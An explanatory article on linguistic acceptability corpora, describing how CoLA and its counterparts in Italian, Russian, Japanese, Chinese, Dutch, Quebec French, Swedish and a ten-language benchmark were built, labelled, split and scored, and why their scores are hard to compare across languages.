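# Linguistic acceptability benchmarks beyond English and the comparison of language models across languages

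## What an acceptability corpus is and how models are tested on one

An acceptability corpus is a collection of sentences labelled by whether they sound natural and well formed to native speakers. "They can sing" is labelled acceptable, and "Maryann should leaving" is labelled unacceptable. Such judgements have been linguists' main evidence about grammar since the 1950s. More recently, computer scientists have used them to test how much grammar a language model, a program that learns to predict text, has picked up. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced the best-known collection, the English Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, or CoLA. Researchers have since followed its design to build corpora for Swedish, Italian, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Dutch and other languages. These corpora use sentences from different sources and label them by different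 rules, so a higher score on the Italian corpus than on the Russian one doesn't necessarily mean that a model has a better grasp of Italian.

### Acceptability and grammaticality

Acceptability is how natural and well formed a sentence seems to native speakers. Grammaticality is whether the sentence follows the rules of the language, as a theory of its grammar states them. According to Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, experimenters can measure acceptability by asking people to rate sentences, but nobody can observe grammaticality directly. It is one of the factors that affect people's judgements, along with the plausibility of the meaning and the effort of processing the words.

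Acceptability and grammaticality usually coincide, but not always. Leivada and Westergaard (2020), in *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences*, use "More people have been to Russia than I have" as an example of an ungrammatical sentence that speakers accept. People rate it highly in experiments, yet "more people" requires a comparison between the sizes of two groups, and "I" supplies no second group. When asked what the sentence means, speakers who accept it offer readings such as "people have been to Russia more times than I have", which the words do not express. Tubau, Etxeberria and colleagues (2020), in *What Are (Un)Acceptability and (Un)Grammaticality?*, note that speakers also reject some grammatical sentences because the structure is hard to work out.

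A corpus label could stand for either grammaticality or acceptability, and the literature is inconsistent about which. Warstadt and colleagues draw the distinction in a footnote, but their abstract describes CoLA's sentences as "labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical". *Revisiting Acceptability Judgements* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a Chinese corpus that gives every sentence two labels. The linguist label is the judgement printed in the source publication, and the crowd label combines the judgements of several native speakers. Hu and colleagues take the linguist label to reflect grammaticality and the crowd label to reflect acceptability.

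Linguists print their judgements as marks in front of an example. The usual meanings are these, with the treatment that each mark received in CoLA:

| Mark | Usual meaning | Treatment in CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| none | acceptable | acceptable |
| ? | slightly odd | excluded |
| ?? | seriously doubtful | unacceptable |
| \*? | close to unacceptable | unacceptable |
| \* | unacceptable | unacceptable |
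| # | well formed, but odd in meaning or context | excluded |

Leivada and Westergaard point out that the uses of these symbols vary and overlap, so one author may mark a sentence ?? where another would mark it \*. Judgements come in degrees, so any corpus with two labels has to set a cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable.

### How CoLA was built

Native speakers rarely write or say unacceptable sentences, so a corpus builder has to find them elsewhere. Warstadt and colleagues collected 10,657 sentences from 23 linguistics publications, a literature in which linguists mark their examples as acceptable or not and an unacceptable example is usually bad for one identifiable reason. The largest contributors were an undergraduate syntax textbook (1,965 sentences), a reference work on the behaviour of English verbs (1,459) and a 1967 dissertation largely about which parts of a sentence a question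 word can come from (1,029). The corpus uses the linguists' labels wherever possible. The base rate, meaning the share of acceptable sentences, is 70.5% overall but ranges from 57.1% in an article on relative clauses to 84.5% in one of the textbooks.

Turning printed examples into data took a lot of editing. Marks of doubtful acceptability were a minor problem, since they appeared on fewer than 3% of examples. Authors also often combine two sentences into one, as in "Betsy buttered (\*at) the toast", which is acceptable only without "at". Warstadt and colleagues split such examples into two entries with opposite labels. They also completed fragments, turning "The Bill's book" into "The Bill's book has a red cover", which is still unacceptable.

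They also removed four kinds of unacceptable example:

- "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour" is strange only because of what people know about falling.
- "He loves John" is bad only if "he" is John, and there is no simple way to make a classifier consider that reading alone.
- "Prepositions are good to end sentences with" breaks a rule that people learn at school and not as part of acquiring their language.
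- "This train is arrivable" contains an invented word that a model of the time would not have had in its vocabulary.

The filter removed only unacceptable sentences, so it raised the base rate of acceptable ones. Differences in base rate between corpora may therefore partly reflect differences in their filters.

Finally, CoLA restricts its vocabulary to the 100,000 most frequent words of the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of British English. Where an example used a rarer word, Warstadt and colleagues replaced it by hand with one that behaves the same way. For example, they changed "unscrews" to "detaches" in "That new handle unscrews easily". This suited the models of 2018, many of which took whole words as input and had no entry for rare ones.

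They then divided the corpus by source. Seventeen publications supplied the 8,551 training sentences, along with 527 sentences for development (tuning a model before the final test) and 530 for testing. These development and test sentences are in-domain because they share their sources with the training sentences. The other six publications supplied the out-of-domain sentences, 516 for development and 533 for testing. A classifier that has learned the topics common in particular textbooks, rather than English grammar in general, should do worse on the out-of-domain sentences.

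The 2018 classifiers scored lower on sentences from publications held out of training (out-of-domain) than on sentences from the publications they were trained on (in-domain). The best one scored 0.341 in-domain and 0.281 out-of-domain, on a scale where 0 means no correlation with the labels and 1 means perfect agreement. The size of the drop depends heavily on which publications are held out. When Warstadt and colleagues tried five other divisions, the average gap ranged from 0.162 in favour of in-domain sentences to 0.024 in favour of out-of-domain ones.

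Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) included CoLA among the nine English tasks of the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), a benchmark with a public leaderboard, because they wanted existing datasets that the field already considered challenging. GLUE reports one score for the in-domain and out-of-domain test sentences together, so the leaderboard doesn't show the difference in performance that the division was meant to measure. After models overtook the estimate of human performance on GLUE as a whole, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) kept only its two hardest tasks in the successor benchmark, SuperGLUE. According to Hu and colleagues, they left CoLA out because models had surpassed people on it. Researchers still use the corpus. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a study of networks that send each input through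 only some of their parts, includes it among five GLUE tasks.

### Three ways to test a model

The first method, **fine-tuning**, turns the model into a classifier. A researcher takes a model pretrained on a large body of ordinary text and adds a small output layer that converts the model's internal representation of a sentence into a number between 0 and 1. Further training on labelled sentences adjusts the model so that these numbers match the labels as closely as possible. For example, the training set might label "The baby slept" acceptable and "The baby slept the cot" unacceptable, along with thousands of other sentences. The test set contains sentences the model has never seen, such as "The guests arrived the hotel". If the model outputs 0.08 for this sentence and the cut-off is 0.5, the output counts as "unacceptable", which is correct.

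The resulting score reflects both what the model learned in pretraining and what it learned from the labels. On CoLA, pretraining seems to contribute more. Warstadt and colleagues found that their classifiers learned much of what they could from the full 8,551 training sentences with only 300, and concluded that the labels mostly taught the classifiers to use grammatical information already learned in pretraining. But they kept the pretrained part of their classifiers frozen, so the result applies only loosely to the now common practice of adjusting the whole model.

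Prompting a model that can follow instructions requires no further training. The researcher types a question such as 'Is "Every of the windows was open" an acceptable English sentence? Answer yes or no.' The correct answer is "no". The prompt may also include a few labelled sentences to show what sort of judgement the researcher wants. These examples can matter because "acceptable" in everyday English also covers politeness and good taste, so a wrong answer may come from a misreading of the question rather than a gap in grammar.

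**Comparing probabilities.** The third method requires no verdict from the model. Many language models work from left to right and give every possible next word a probability, given the words so far. Multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole sentence of *n* words:

$$P(w_1 \ldots w_n) = P(w_1)\times P(w_2 \mid w_1)\times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid w_1 \ldots w_{n-1})$$

The researcher computes this probability for both members of a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one acceptable and one not. An example is "The paintings by that artist are expensive" and "The paintings by that artist is expensive". The first five words are the same, so they contribute equally to both products. Suppose the model then gives "are" a probability of 0.08 and "is" 0.02, and gives "expensive" 0.010 after "are" and 0.012 after "is". The products for these last two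 words are 0.0008 and 0.00024, so the acceptable sentence is more than three times as probable and the model passes this item. The model's score is the share of pairs it gets right, and random guessing would average 50%.

The probability of a single sentence is not a reliable measure of its acceptability, because it also depends on word frequency and sentence length. Lau and colleagues give the example of "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak", which are about equally acceptable, although the second is much less probable because "yak" is a rare word. Longer sentences also tend to be less probable, because each extra word multiplies the probability by another number below 1. A fixed cut-off doesn't solve the problem. The probabilities of all possible sentences add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more. Any cut-off above 0 admits only a finite number of sentences,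 while a language has no limit on how many acceptable sentences it can contain. Lau and colleagues adjust the probability, most simply by dividing its logarithm by the sentence's length. A well-made minimal pair largely avoids the problem, because both sentences have nearly the same words and length.

Testing a model on pairs shows which of two sentences it scores higher, but not whether it classifies the worse one as unacceptable. Warstadt and colleagues preferred single sentences because most theories of grammar also classify sentences one at a time as acceptable or not.

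### Accuracy, recall and the Matthews correlation coefficient

When the test consists of single sentences, every answer falls into one of four cells of a confusion table:

| | Model answers "acceptable" | Model answers "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| **Label: acceptable** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **Label: unacceptable** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that match the label, (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN). Recall looks at one class at a time. For acceptable sentences it is TP / (TP + FN), the share of them that the model recognises as acceptable; for unacceptable sentences it is TN / (TN + FP). The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four cells:

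$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1, where every answer is wrong, to 1, where every answer is right. It is 0 when the model classifies acceptable and unacceptable sentences as "acceptable" at the same rate, which means its answers carry no information about the labels. Many papers report the coefficient multiplied by 100.

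Accuracy is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If 845 of 1,000 test sentences are acceptable, a program that always answers "acceptable" has an accuracy of 84.5% without having learned anything. Its recall is 100% for acceptable sentences and 0% for unacceptable ones. Its MCC is undefined because the numerator and denominator are both 0, so researchers set the score to 0 by convention. Wang and colleagues list an MCC of 0 for a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer on a diagnostic test in SuperGLUE.

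Another model might catch 93 of the 155 unacceptable sentences and wrongly reject 93 of the 845 acceptable ones. It would be right 752 + 93 = 845 times, so its accuracy would again be exactly 84.5%, and its MCC would be about 0.46.

Accuracy can rank two real systems in the wrong order. One classifier that Warstadt and colleagues tested had learned only to tell real sentences from computer-generated fakes. Its in-domain accuracy was 72.8% and its MCC was 0.196. Another, which had also trained on CoLA's labels, had a lower accuracy, 70.6%, but a higher MCC, 0.300. For this reason, MCC has become the standard score for CoLA, although it changes with the proportion of acceptable sentences in the test set, even when a model's recall on acceptable and unacceptable sentences stays the same.

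People do not reach an MCC of 1 either. Five linguistics doctoral students judged 200 CoLA sentences for Warstadt and colleagues, and their majority verdict scored 0.713 against the printed labels. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) gave crowdworkers 20 practice sentences and measured 0.664, barely above the 0.654 of the best system at the time. People were further ahead on the sentences where all five crowdworkers agreed, where they scored 0.836 and BERT, a widely used pretrained model, scored 0.692. Choosing sentences by human agreement raises the human score, but BERT was still well behind on the cases that people found clear.

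## Taking sentences and labels from linguists' publications

Most corpora in other languages follow CoLA's procedure. Their builders choose publications, copy out the examples, discard some, edit others, convert the printed marks into two labels and split the sentences into training and test sets. Their choices differ at every step, even when they say they built the corpus the same way as CoLA.

*Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Acceptability Judgments with the Italian CoLA corpus* (Trotta, Guarasci and colleagues, 2021) introduced ItaCoLA, the Italian corpus. *RuCoLA* (Mikhailov, Shamardina and colleagues, 2022) covers Russian, with an in-domain part from linguists and an out-of-domain part of machine-generated sentences. *JCoLA* (Someya, Sugimoto and Oseki, 2023) covers Japanese, and CoLAC (Hu and colleagues) covers Chinese. *Dutch CoLA* (Abdi, Brouwer and colleagues) uses nine volumes of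 Dutch grammar. *QFrCoLA* (Beauchemin and Khoury, 2025), which covers Quebec French, instead uses a government language office's advice on usage.

| Corpus | Sentences | Sources | Acceptable | Doubtful marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ItaCoLA (Italian) | 9,722 | 12 linguistics publications | 84.5% | no rule given |
| RuCoLA, in-domain part (Russian) | 9,837 | 8 linguistic sources, school-exam tasks | 74.5% | ?? and \*? unacceptable |
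| JCoLA (Japanese) | 10,020 | textbooks, handbooks, 26 journal articles | 82.0% | ? and (?) removed |
| CoLAC (Chinese) | 7,495 | a textbook, a handbook, 68 journal articles | about 66% (crowd label) | no rule given |
| Dutch CoLA | 24,693 | 9 volumes of grammar | 50% in development and test sets | ?? and \*? unacceptable; ? and (?) in a separate file of 1,199 |
| QFrCoLA (Quebec French) | 25,153 | 2,667 articles of usage advice | 69.5% | none in the source |

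*CatCoLA* contains 10,443 sentences with the judgements printed in Catalan reference grammars. HuLU, a set of Hungarian language tests, includes 9,076 sentences from three linguistics books, but their labels come from a majority vote of four annotators, not from the books.

### What the sentences test

In Italian, "Questa donna mi ha colpito" ("This woman has impressed me") is acceptable, but "Questa donna mi hanno colpito" is not, because "donna" is singular and "hanno" is the plural form of "have". This is ordinary subject-verb agreement, with the verb almost next to its subject.

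One of the unacceptable Russian sentences is "Ja ne ljublju kogo-libo", word for word "I not love anyone". The English equivalent, "I don't love anyone", is acceptable, but a plain negative sentence in Russian needs the negative pronoun "nikogo" ("nobody") instead of "kogo-libo". Mikhailov and colleagues class the error as semantic because it concerns the kind of pronoun that can occur under negation.

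Japanese verbs do not change with the person or number of the subject, but they can change to show respect for the subject. "Ito-sensei-ga Mary-o o-home-ni-nat-ta" means "Professor Ito praised Mary". Here "ga" marks the subject, "o" marks the object, and the verb is in a respectful form. Swapping the names gives "Mary-ga Ito-sensei-o o-home-ni-nat-ta", which is unacceptable because the verb now shows respect for Mary. Someya and colleagues classify such sentences as verbal agreement. To judge them, a model has to identify the subject, as in Italian, but it also has to use information about social status. A score for "agreement" in Japanese therefore measures a different ability from a score for "agreement" in Italian.

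Verbal agreement is one of twelve phenomena that Someya and colleagues annotated in the sentences from journal articles. They annotated 545 sentences for argument structure, which concerns the nouns that a verb takes and their case endings, but only 11 for control and raising, which concerns verbs such as "fail" in "fail to build a house". One more correct answer would raise a model's accuracy on those 11 sentences by 9 percentage points.

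Other teams categorized grammar differently. Trotta and colleagues annotated 2,088 Italian sentences for nine phenomena, and Mikhailov and colleagues sorted the unacceptable Russian sentences only into broad classes such as syntax and semantics. Hu and colleagues used 18 categories for their Chinese development and test sentences, and some of these categories have no close counterpart in European languages. The Chinese word "ba", for instance, lets a speaker put the object before the verb, but only with certain verbs. "Wo hui ba ta hen yibeizi" ("I will hate him all my life") is acceptable, but replacing "hen" ("hate") with "pa" ("fear") makes it unacceptable.

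### Choosing publications and copying their examples

Most Italian linguistics textbooks have no free digital edition, so Trotta and colleagues copied out about 10,000 sentences by hand. Mikhailov and colleagues preferred Russian sources with digital text good enough to make manual copying unnecessary.

The choice of books affects which errors a benchmark contains. Four books on meaning and negation supply 6,248 of the 9,837 in-domain Russian sentences, nearly two-thirds. Accordingly, 40.2% of the unacceptable sentences in this part contain a semantic error, 53.3% a syntactic error and 6.6% an error in the form of a word. More syntax textbooks and fewer studies of tense and negation would have produced a different mix of errors for the same language.

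Many of the Italian examples come from linguists who vary a simple sentence and check the results against native speakers' intuitions. Starting from "I bambini hanno calpestato le aiuole" ("The children trampled the flowerbeds"), for example, one can drop the object ("I bambini hanno calpestato") or replace it with a pronoun ("I bambini le hanno calpestate"). ItaCoLA therefore contains many short sentences that are variants of each other. Its sentences average 6 tokens (words and punctuation marks), compared with 11 in RuCoLA.

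The share of acceptable sentences varies at least as much between books in one language as between languages. It runs from 74.4% in a study of verb classes to 97.7% in a general textbook among the Italian sources, and from 49.7% to 90.8% among the Russian linguistic sources. The share in a corpus therefore depends heavily on how often particular authors chose to print unacceptable sentences.

The Russian corpus also includes 1,444 sentences from the Unified State Exam, Russia's school-leaving and university entrance exam. Pupils must find wrongly formed words and faulty syntax in these tasks, and only 36.6% of the sentences are acceptable. The exam sentences make up 15% of the in-domain part but more than a third of that part's unacceptable sentences. Without them, its share of acceptable sentences would rise from 74.5% to about 81%.

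School exams test the standard language, which is not always the language that people speak. RuCoLA labels one sentence unacceptable because it contains "ihnie", a colloquial word for "their" that many Russians use and that teachers correct to "ih". Warstadt and colleagues removed English examples that broke only a school rule, but RuCoLA includes at least some similar Russian examples.

For Japanese, Someya and colleagues went through all 133 articles that the *Journal of East Asian Linguistics* published from 2006 to 2015. They took 2,252 judgements from 26 articles on Japanese syntax, including examples in footnotes and appendices. With the examples they took from textbooks and handbooks, they had 11,984 sentences, of which 10,020 are in the final corpus.

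Like CoLA's builders, the Dutch compilers had to split examples that combine several sentences. They turned "{Dat / \*dit} wist ik niet" into two entries, an acceptable one with "dat" ("I didn't know that") and an unacceptable one with "dit" ("this").

Copying labels is risky when a single star applies to two alternatives. The Dutch word "fles" ("bottle") takes "deze" for "this" and "die" for "that", never "dit" or "dat". Dutch CoLA correctly labels "Ik drink dit fles bier" ("I drink this bottle of beer") unacceptable, but it labels "Ik drink dat fles bier" acceptable. A neighbouring pair about a piece of cheese has the same fault, with "deze stuk kaas" labelled unacceptable and the equally wrong "die stuk kaas" acceptable. Most likely the book printed one star before both wrong words, and the copyist applied it only to the first. A model with good Dutch would lose points for rejecting the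 mislabelled sentences.

### Leaving sentences out

Trotta and colleagues excluded four kinds of sentence from ItaCoLA:

- Italian translations of examples from other languages, because the syntax of the original language can make the judgement ambiguous.
- Isolated phrases, such as a noun phrase without a verb.
- Sentences that even a native speaker would find hard to judge without context, including technical statements and extracts from novels, films or newspapers.
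- Sentences with extremely convoluted syntax and many subordinate clauses, one inside another.

Linguists often use convoluted sentences as borderline cases when they explain dependencies between distant words. Leaving these sentences out probably makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes some that would be hardest for a model.

Trotta and colleagues say that they followed CoLA's criteria for excluding sentences, but the two lists have little in common. CoLA's criteria exclude only unacceptable sentences, based on why they are unacceptable, while the Italian criteria exclude certain types of sentence whether or not they are acceptable. For CoLA, Warstadt and colleagues also completed phrases to make full sentences instead of discarding them.

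The five exclusions from the Chinese dataset are closer to CoLA's. Hu and colleagues removed examples that are odd because of their meaning or context rather than their syntax, examples that are bad only with a particular stress or intonation, and examples that depend on two expressions referring to the same person or thing. They also removed conversations and sentences in dialect or classical Chinese.

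The Chinese and Russian corpora probably differ most in how they treat meaning. Hu and colleagues set out to remove semantic errors from the Chinese corpus, while such errors account for two-fifths of the unacceptable in-domain sentences in the Russian one. A model that handles syntax well but misses semantic errors would lose far more points in Russian than in Chinese.

Benchmark builders also disagree about how to treat sentences that are acceptable on only one reading. The Dutch rule is to label them acceptable. An example is "Slaap ze!", which is bad if it means "sleep them" but fine as a way of saying "sleep well". RuCoLA labels "Ivan prileg, chtoby on otdokhnul" ("Ivan lay down so that he would have a rest") unacceptable. That label is correct if "he" is Ivan, because Russian would then use an infinitive. If "he" is somebody else, the sentence is grammatical and only the situation is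 strange. The Dutch rule would label this sentence acceptable, and the Chinese rule would exclude it.

Someya and colleagues' exclusions from the Japanese data include unacceptable examples that depend on context, sentences on which, according to the source, speakers disagree, and sentences that fit none of their twelve phenomena. The Dutch compilers left out everything their sources described as dialectal, colloquial or otherwise non-standard, whereas the Russian exam items include non-standard forms as errors.

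Mikhailov and colleagues also used two automatic filters. They kept only sentences of 4 to 30 tokens in which at least 60% of the tokens occur more than once per million words in the Russian National Corpus. They deliberately set the second threshold low because some of the errors they wanted to include are nonexistent words, such as "krasivshe", a wrongly formed word for "more beautiful", comparable to "beautifuller" in English. CoLA excluded sentences with invented words of this kind.

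### Editing what remains

Linguists discussing a noun phrase often print only that phrase. Someya and colleagues turned such fragments into sentences, for example by expanding "John's book" to "John's book is red". The Dutch compilers did the same, for instance expanding "een lekkere glas wijn" ("a nice glass of wine", with the wrong ending on the adjective) to "Ik drink een lekkere glas wijn" ("I drink a nice glass of wine"). They recorded these expansions in a separate column, so researchers who worry that the additions affect the results can exclude those sentences.

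Trotta and colleagues replaced rare words, as in CoLA. They reduced every word to its dictionary form, looked it up in a frequency list from a corpus of Italian web texts, and checked by hand every word with a frequency below 45. They changed 130 sentences as a result. In "L'artrosi ha anchilosato le mani di Filippo" ("Arthrosis has stiffened Filippo's hands"), they replaced the medical verb "anchilosato" with "paralizzato" ("paralysed"). They left the rare word in another 17 sentences because they found no substitute that would preserve the meaning without duplicating an existing sentence. They also replaced old-fashioned names with common ones from national statistics, so Filippo became Raffaele.

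The label of an edited sentence is a judgement about the original, so it may be wrong for the new version. This risk is small when only a name changes. It is greater when a verb changes, because two verbs of similar meaning can allow different constructions, and many of the Italian sources are about such differences. But 130 of the 9,722 sentences were changed, so even several wrong labels would hardly affect an overall score.

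### From printed marks to two labels

All the corpora that use linguists' labels treat unmarked sentences as acceptable and starred ones as unacceptable, but they differ in how they treat the marks in between. The English and Japanese corpora exclude sentences with a single question mark. Dutch CoLA labels them unacceptable but puts them in a separate file with the other mildly doubtful cases, outside both the training and test sets. The English, Russian and Dutch corpora label sentences marked \*? unacceptable.

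Someya and colleagues also removed sentences marked # or %. Linguists commonly use % when some speakers accept a sentence and others do not. The paper gives no rule for marks of stronger doubt, but one of its examples is marked ?\*, so Someya and colleagues seem to have kept at least some sentences that an author found close to unacceptable.

Neither Trotta and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues explain how they treated sentences that linguists had marked as doubtful. This matters less for the Chinese data, because Hu and colleagues used the crowd labels in their experiments and kept the linguists' labels alongside them. In the Italian data, the linguist's judgement is the only label, so it is unclear how bad a sentence had to be to count as unacceptable.

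The mildly doubtful sentences are too few to change a score much. They make up 1,199 of the 25,892 sentences in Dutch CoLA, or 4.6%, and an even smaller share in English. Dutch CoLA records the original mark for every sentence, so researchers can move the cutoff and see how much the scores change.

Even carefully converted labels record the linguist's opinion, which other speakers may not share. Abdi and colleagues name this as a limitation of their corpus. Someya and colleagues removed 380 journal sentences after a panel of native speakers disagreed with the printed judgement.

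### Dividing the sentences

CoLA holds out whole publications, whereas Trotta and colleagues split each of their twelve sources proportionally across 7,801 training, 946 development and 975 test sentences. This keeps the share of acceptable sentences equal across the three sets, but it makes the test easier in two ways. A classifier can learn that sentences resembling those in a certain textbook are nearly always acceptable. Close variants of a sentence can also be separated, for instance with "Questa donna mi ha colpito" in the training set and its unacceptable variant in the test set.

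For an out-of-domain test, Trotta and colleagues used a different Italian dataset, in which ordinary speakers had rated 1,683 sentences from psycholinguistic studies on a scale from 1 to 7. They counted an average of 3.5 or more as acceptable, although the midpoint of the scale is 4, so a sentence averaging 3.7 counts as acceptable even though speakers on the whole found it slightly bad. The two Italian tests differ in their sources, grammatical phenomena and labelling method, so a drop in the score could come from any of these differences.

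In the Japanese dataset, the in-domain sentences come from textbooks and handbooks (6,919 for training, 865 for development and 865 for testing), and the out-of-domain sentences come from journal articles (685 for development and 686 for testing). Someya and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that has learned from fairly simple judgements can handle the more complex ones that theorists discuss. They therefore chose out-of-domain sentences that are harder as well as from new sources, whereas in CoLA the two sets were meant to differ mainly in source. The share of acceptable sentences is also lower in the articles (73.2%) than in the textbooks and handbooks (83.4%).

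The Russian in-domain sentences are split 80/10/10 into training, development and test sets, each with the same mix of labels, sources and error types. CoLAC has 6,072 training, 492 development and 931 test sentences, and no out-of-domain set. Dutch CoLA has 19,893 training sentences and 2,400 each for development and testing. The Dutch development and test sets contain equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, but the training set does not. A classifier that learns to favor the more frequent label in training will still favor it on the test set, where both labels are equally common.

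### Combining ten languages in one benchmark

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MELA*, brought together more than 46,000 judgements in ten languages. English, Italian, Russian and Chinese come mainly from the existing corpora and provide about 82% of the sentences. Zhang and colleagues collected the rest themselves:

| Language | Sentences | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 2,298 | *The Syntax of Icelandic* |
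| Japanese | 1,661 | *Handbook of Japanese Syntax* |
| French | 1,433 | *The Syntax of French* |
| Spanish | 1,088 | *The Syntax of Spanish* |
| German | 1,045 | *The Syntax of German* |
| Arabic | 1,017 | *The Syntax of Arabic* |

Zhang and colleagues paid linguistics graduate students to extract the examples, which took about a month for most languages and three months for Icelandic. The students converted the Arabic examples from Latin letters into Arabic script. The researchers discarded 99 sentences in dialect and 13 in classical Japanese from the Japanese handbook. They also completed fragments and removed judgements that depend on intonation, pronoun reference or the interpretation of meaning. They labelled only sentences marked \* or ?? as unacceptable and unmarked sentences as acceptable. They therefore left out sentences marked \*?, which would be labelled unacceptable in the English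 and Russian parts of the same benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues decided against translating CoLA into the other nine languages, although this would have been quicker and would have given every language the same test sentences. They rejected translation because a construction that is unacceptable in one language may be acceptable in another. For example, the unacceptable Russian sentence about not loving anyone becomes acceptable when translated into English. Translated text also tends to sound unnatural, which would interfere with a test of naturalness.

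The alternative also has a drawback, because each new language depends on a single book and therefore on the judgements and interests of its author or authors. Zhang and colleagues expect these books to cover a wide range of phenomena, because each is an overview of a language's whole syntax. That is plausible, but the Arabic and German books may still give different weight to easy and difficult constructions.

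The benchmark also retains differences between the older corpora. Its Chinese labels come from crowd workers, while its English and Italian labels come from linguists. Its English test set consists of CoLA's out-of-domain development sentences, but the Italian and Chinese test sentences come from the same sources as the training sentences. The Russian test set combines machine-generated sentences from RuCoLA with examples from *The Syntax of Russian*, which Zhang and colleagues added so that the set would not be entirely machine-generated. An average over the ten languages therefore mixes results on sources used in training with results on new sources.

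The data for each of the six new languages is split in two ways. The split for fine-tuning has 500 training sentences per language and divides the rest about equally between development and testing. Prompting needs no training set, so the split for it has 100 development sentences per language and leaves the rest for testing. This gives German 945 test sentences instead of 273, which makes the score more stable.

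### When the source prescribes usage

The Quebec French sentences come from the Banque de dépannage linguistique, an online guide to correct French published by the Office québécois de la langue française, a public body that the Quebec government created to protect French in the province. The guide prints recommended examples in green and errors in red. Beauchemin and Khoury labelled the green ones acceptable and the red ones unacceptable.

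The colours make labelling easy, but they do not mean the same as a linguist's star, which marks a sentence that speakers would not accept. A language office often warns against a sentence because people do say it.

One of the red examples is "Sauront-ils rencontrer les besoins de l'enfant?" ("Will they be able to meet the child's needs?"). The guide recommends "répondre aux besoins" and treats "rencontrer les besoins" as a copy of the English "meet the needs". Such anglicisms and their recommended alternatives account for 3,917 of the 25,153 sentences. In another red example, an old man "s'est levé debout", literally "stood up standing", which is redundant. But the corpus also includes "Sa maison est neuf" ("His house is new"), with a masculine adjective for a feminine noun, which French speakers would reject without consulting a guide.

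A model that has read a lot of text from Quebec may accept "rencontrer les besoins" because the phrase is common there. The corpus counts this as an error, although the model may have learned local usage correctly. Conversely, a high score could show that a model has learned the official norm, perhaps from guides like this one. The broad categories do not separate common errors from those that hardly anybody makes, since any category can include both.

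Beauchemin and Khoury acknowledge that their labels illustrate norms and not speakers' feelings, but they conclude from their experiments that the dataset is similar to a set of acceptability judgements. The experiments measured how well models reproduce the labels. Even if models score about as well on the Quebec corpus as on the others, only a survey of speakers could show whether people in Quebec agree with its labels.

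Beauchemin and Khoury's out-of-domain test has 2,675 sentences from the usage advice of the Académie française, which lists right and wrong examples in two side-by-side columns. Only 53.9% of these sentences are acceptable. The Académie also disagrees on some points with the Quebec office, the source of the training set. They report that the Quebec office accepts both "autrice" and "auteure" for a female author, while the Académie accepts only "auteure". A sentence with "autrice" could therefore be labelled acceptable in the training set and unacceptable in the test set, without any change in speakers' grammar.

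## Taking errors from learners, machines and rules

Copying examples out of linguistics books is slow, and the examples may not contain the errors that people tend to make. Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge that both problems affect the part of their Russian corpus that comes from linguists. Other researchers have taken unacceptable sentences from language learners' essays and from the output of translation and paraphrasing programs, or have used a program to introduce errors into correct sentences.

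### Putting one learner error back

Volodina, Mohammed and Klezl (2021) built the Swedish dataset DaLAJ from SweLL, a corpus of essays by adults learning Swedish. Annotators had already rewritten 502 of the essays in standard Swedish and sorted their corrections into 35 categories.

A learner's sentence often contains several errors, so a model could reject it for any of them. To avoid this, Volodina and colleagues started from the corrected sentence and put back a single error. The corrected sentence counts as acceptable and the version with the error as unacceptable. A sentence with three relevant errors therefore produces three pairs. The first version, DaLAJ 1.0, has 4,798 pairs in four categories:

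| Category | Pairs | Learner's version | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word or phrase | 3,442 | busiga ("mischievous") | upptagna ("busy") |
| Word formation | 721 | stressiga (wrong suffix) | stressade ("stressed") |
| Spaces and hyphens in compounds | 546 | jätte konstig | jättekonstig ("very strange") |
| Foreign word | 89 | family | familj ("family") |

The first example comes from the sentence "Alla blir busiga med sociala medier". The learner meant "Everyone is busy with social media", but Swedish "busig", though it looks like "busy", means "mischievous". The annotator replaced "busiga" with "upptagna". DaLAJ includes the sentence with "upptagna" as acceptable and the one with "busiga" as unacceptable.

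Yet the unacceptable sentence breaks no rule of Swedish grammar. The adjective has the right plural ending and position, and the sentence means that social media make everyone mischievous. A native speaker reading it alone might find it odd but could hardly call it impossible. To reject it, a model has to infer what the writer meant. Volodina and colleagues chose these categories because the Swedish benchmark they made the dataset for called for a test focused on meaning. CoLA's builders, by contrast, removed sentences that were strange only because of what people know about the world.

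Learner errors are mistakes that people really make, so a model trained to spot them could help with writing. Another advantage is that the judgements come from people with experience of correcting learners' texts. But an annotator who rewrites an essay is trying to improve it rather than decide whether a native speaker would accept each sentence. One correction in DaLAJ changes "personer" ("persons") to "människor" ("people"), and Volodina and colleagues note that such changes are sometimes a matter of taste.

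### Privacy, repetition and lost context

Essays about a first love or a home town can identify the learners who wrote them. Swedish rules require the university to keep the original essays for ten years, along with a key that links them to the learners' names, so that others can check the research. As long as the key exists, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to the corpus. Researchers have to apply for access, and those outside Europe need approval case by case. All of them must use the corpus only for the purposes the learners consented to.

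A public benchmark cannot work under these conditions. Volodina and colleagues therefore released single sentences in scrambled order and kept only the mother tongue and course level of each writer. They considered including whole paragraphs, since earlier research suggested that more context could help models find errors. But some learners had written their entire essay as one paragraph, so releasing paragraphs could have revealed who wrote them.

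Without the context, some labels no longer make sense. An annotator changed "Ni får inte" ("You may not") to "Ni måste inte", replacing "may" with "must". Both are possible Swedish sentences, and only the rest of the essay could show which one the writer needed. CoLA's sentences rarely have this problem, because linguists usually construct examples to be understood on their own.

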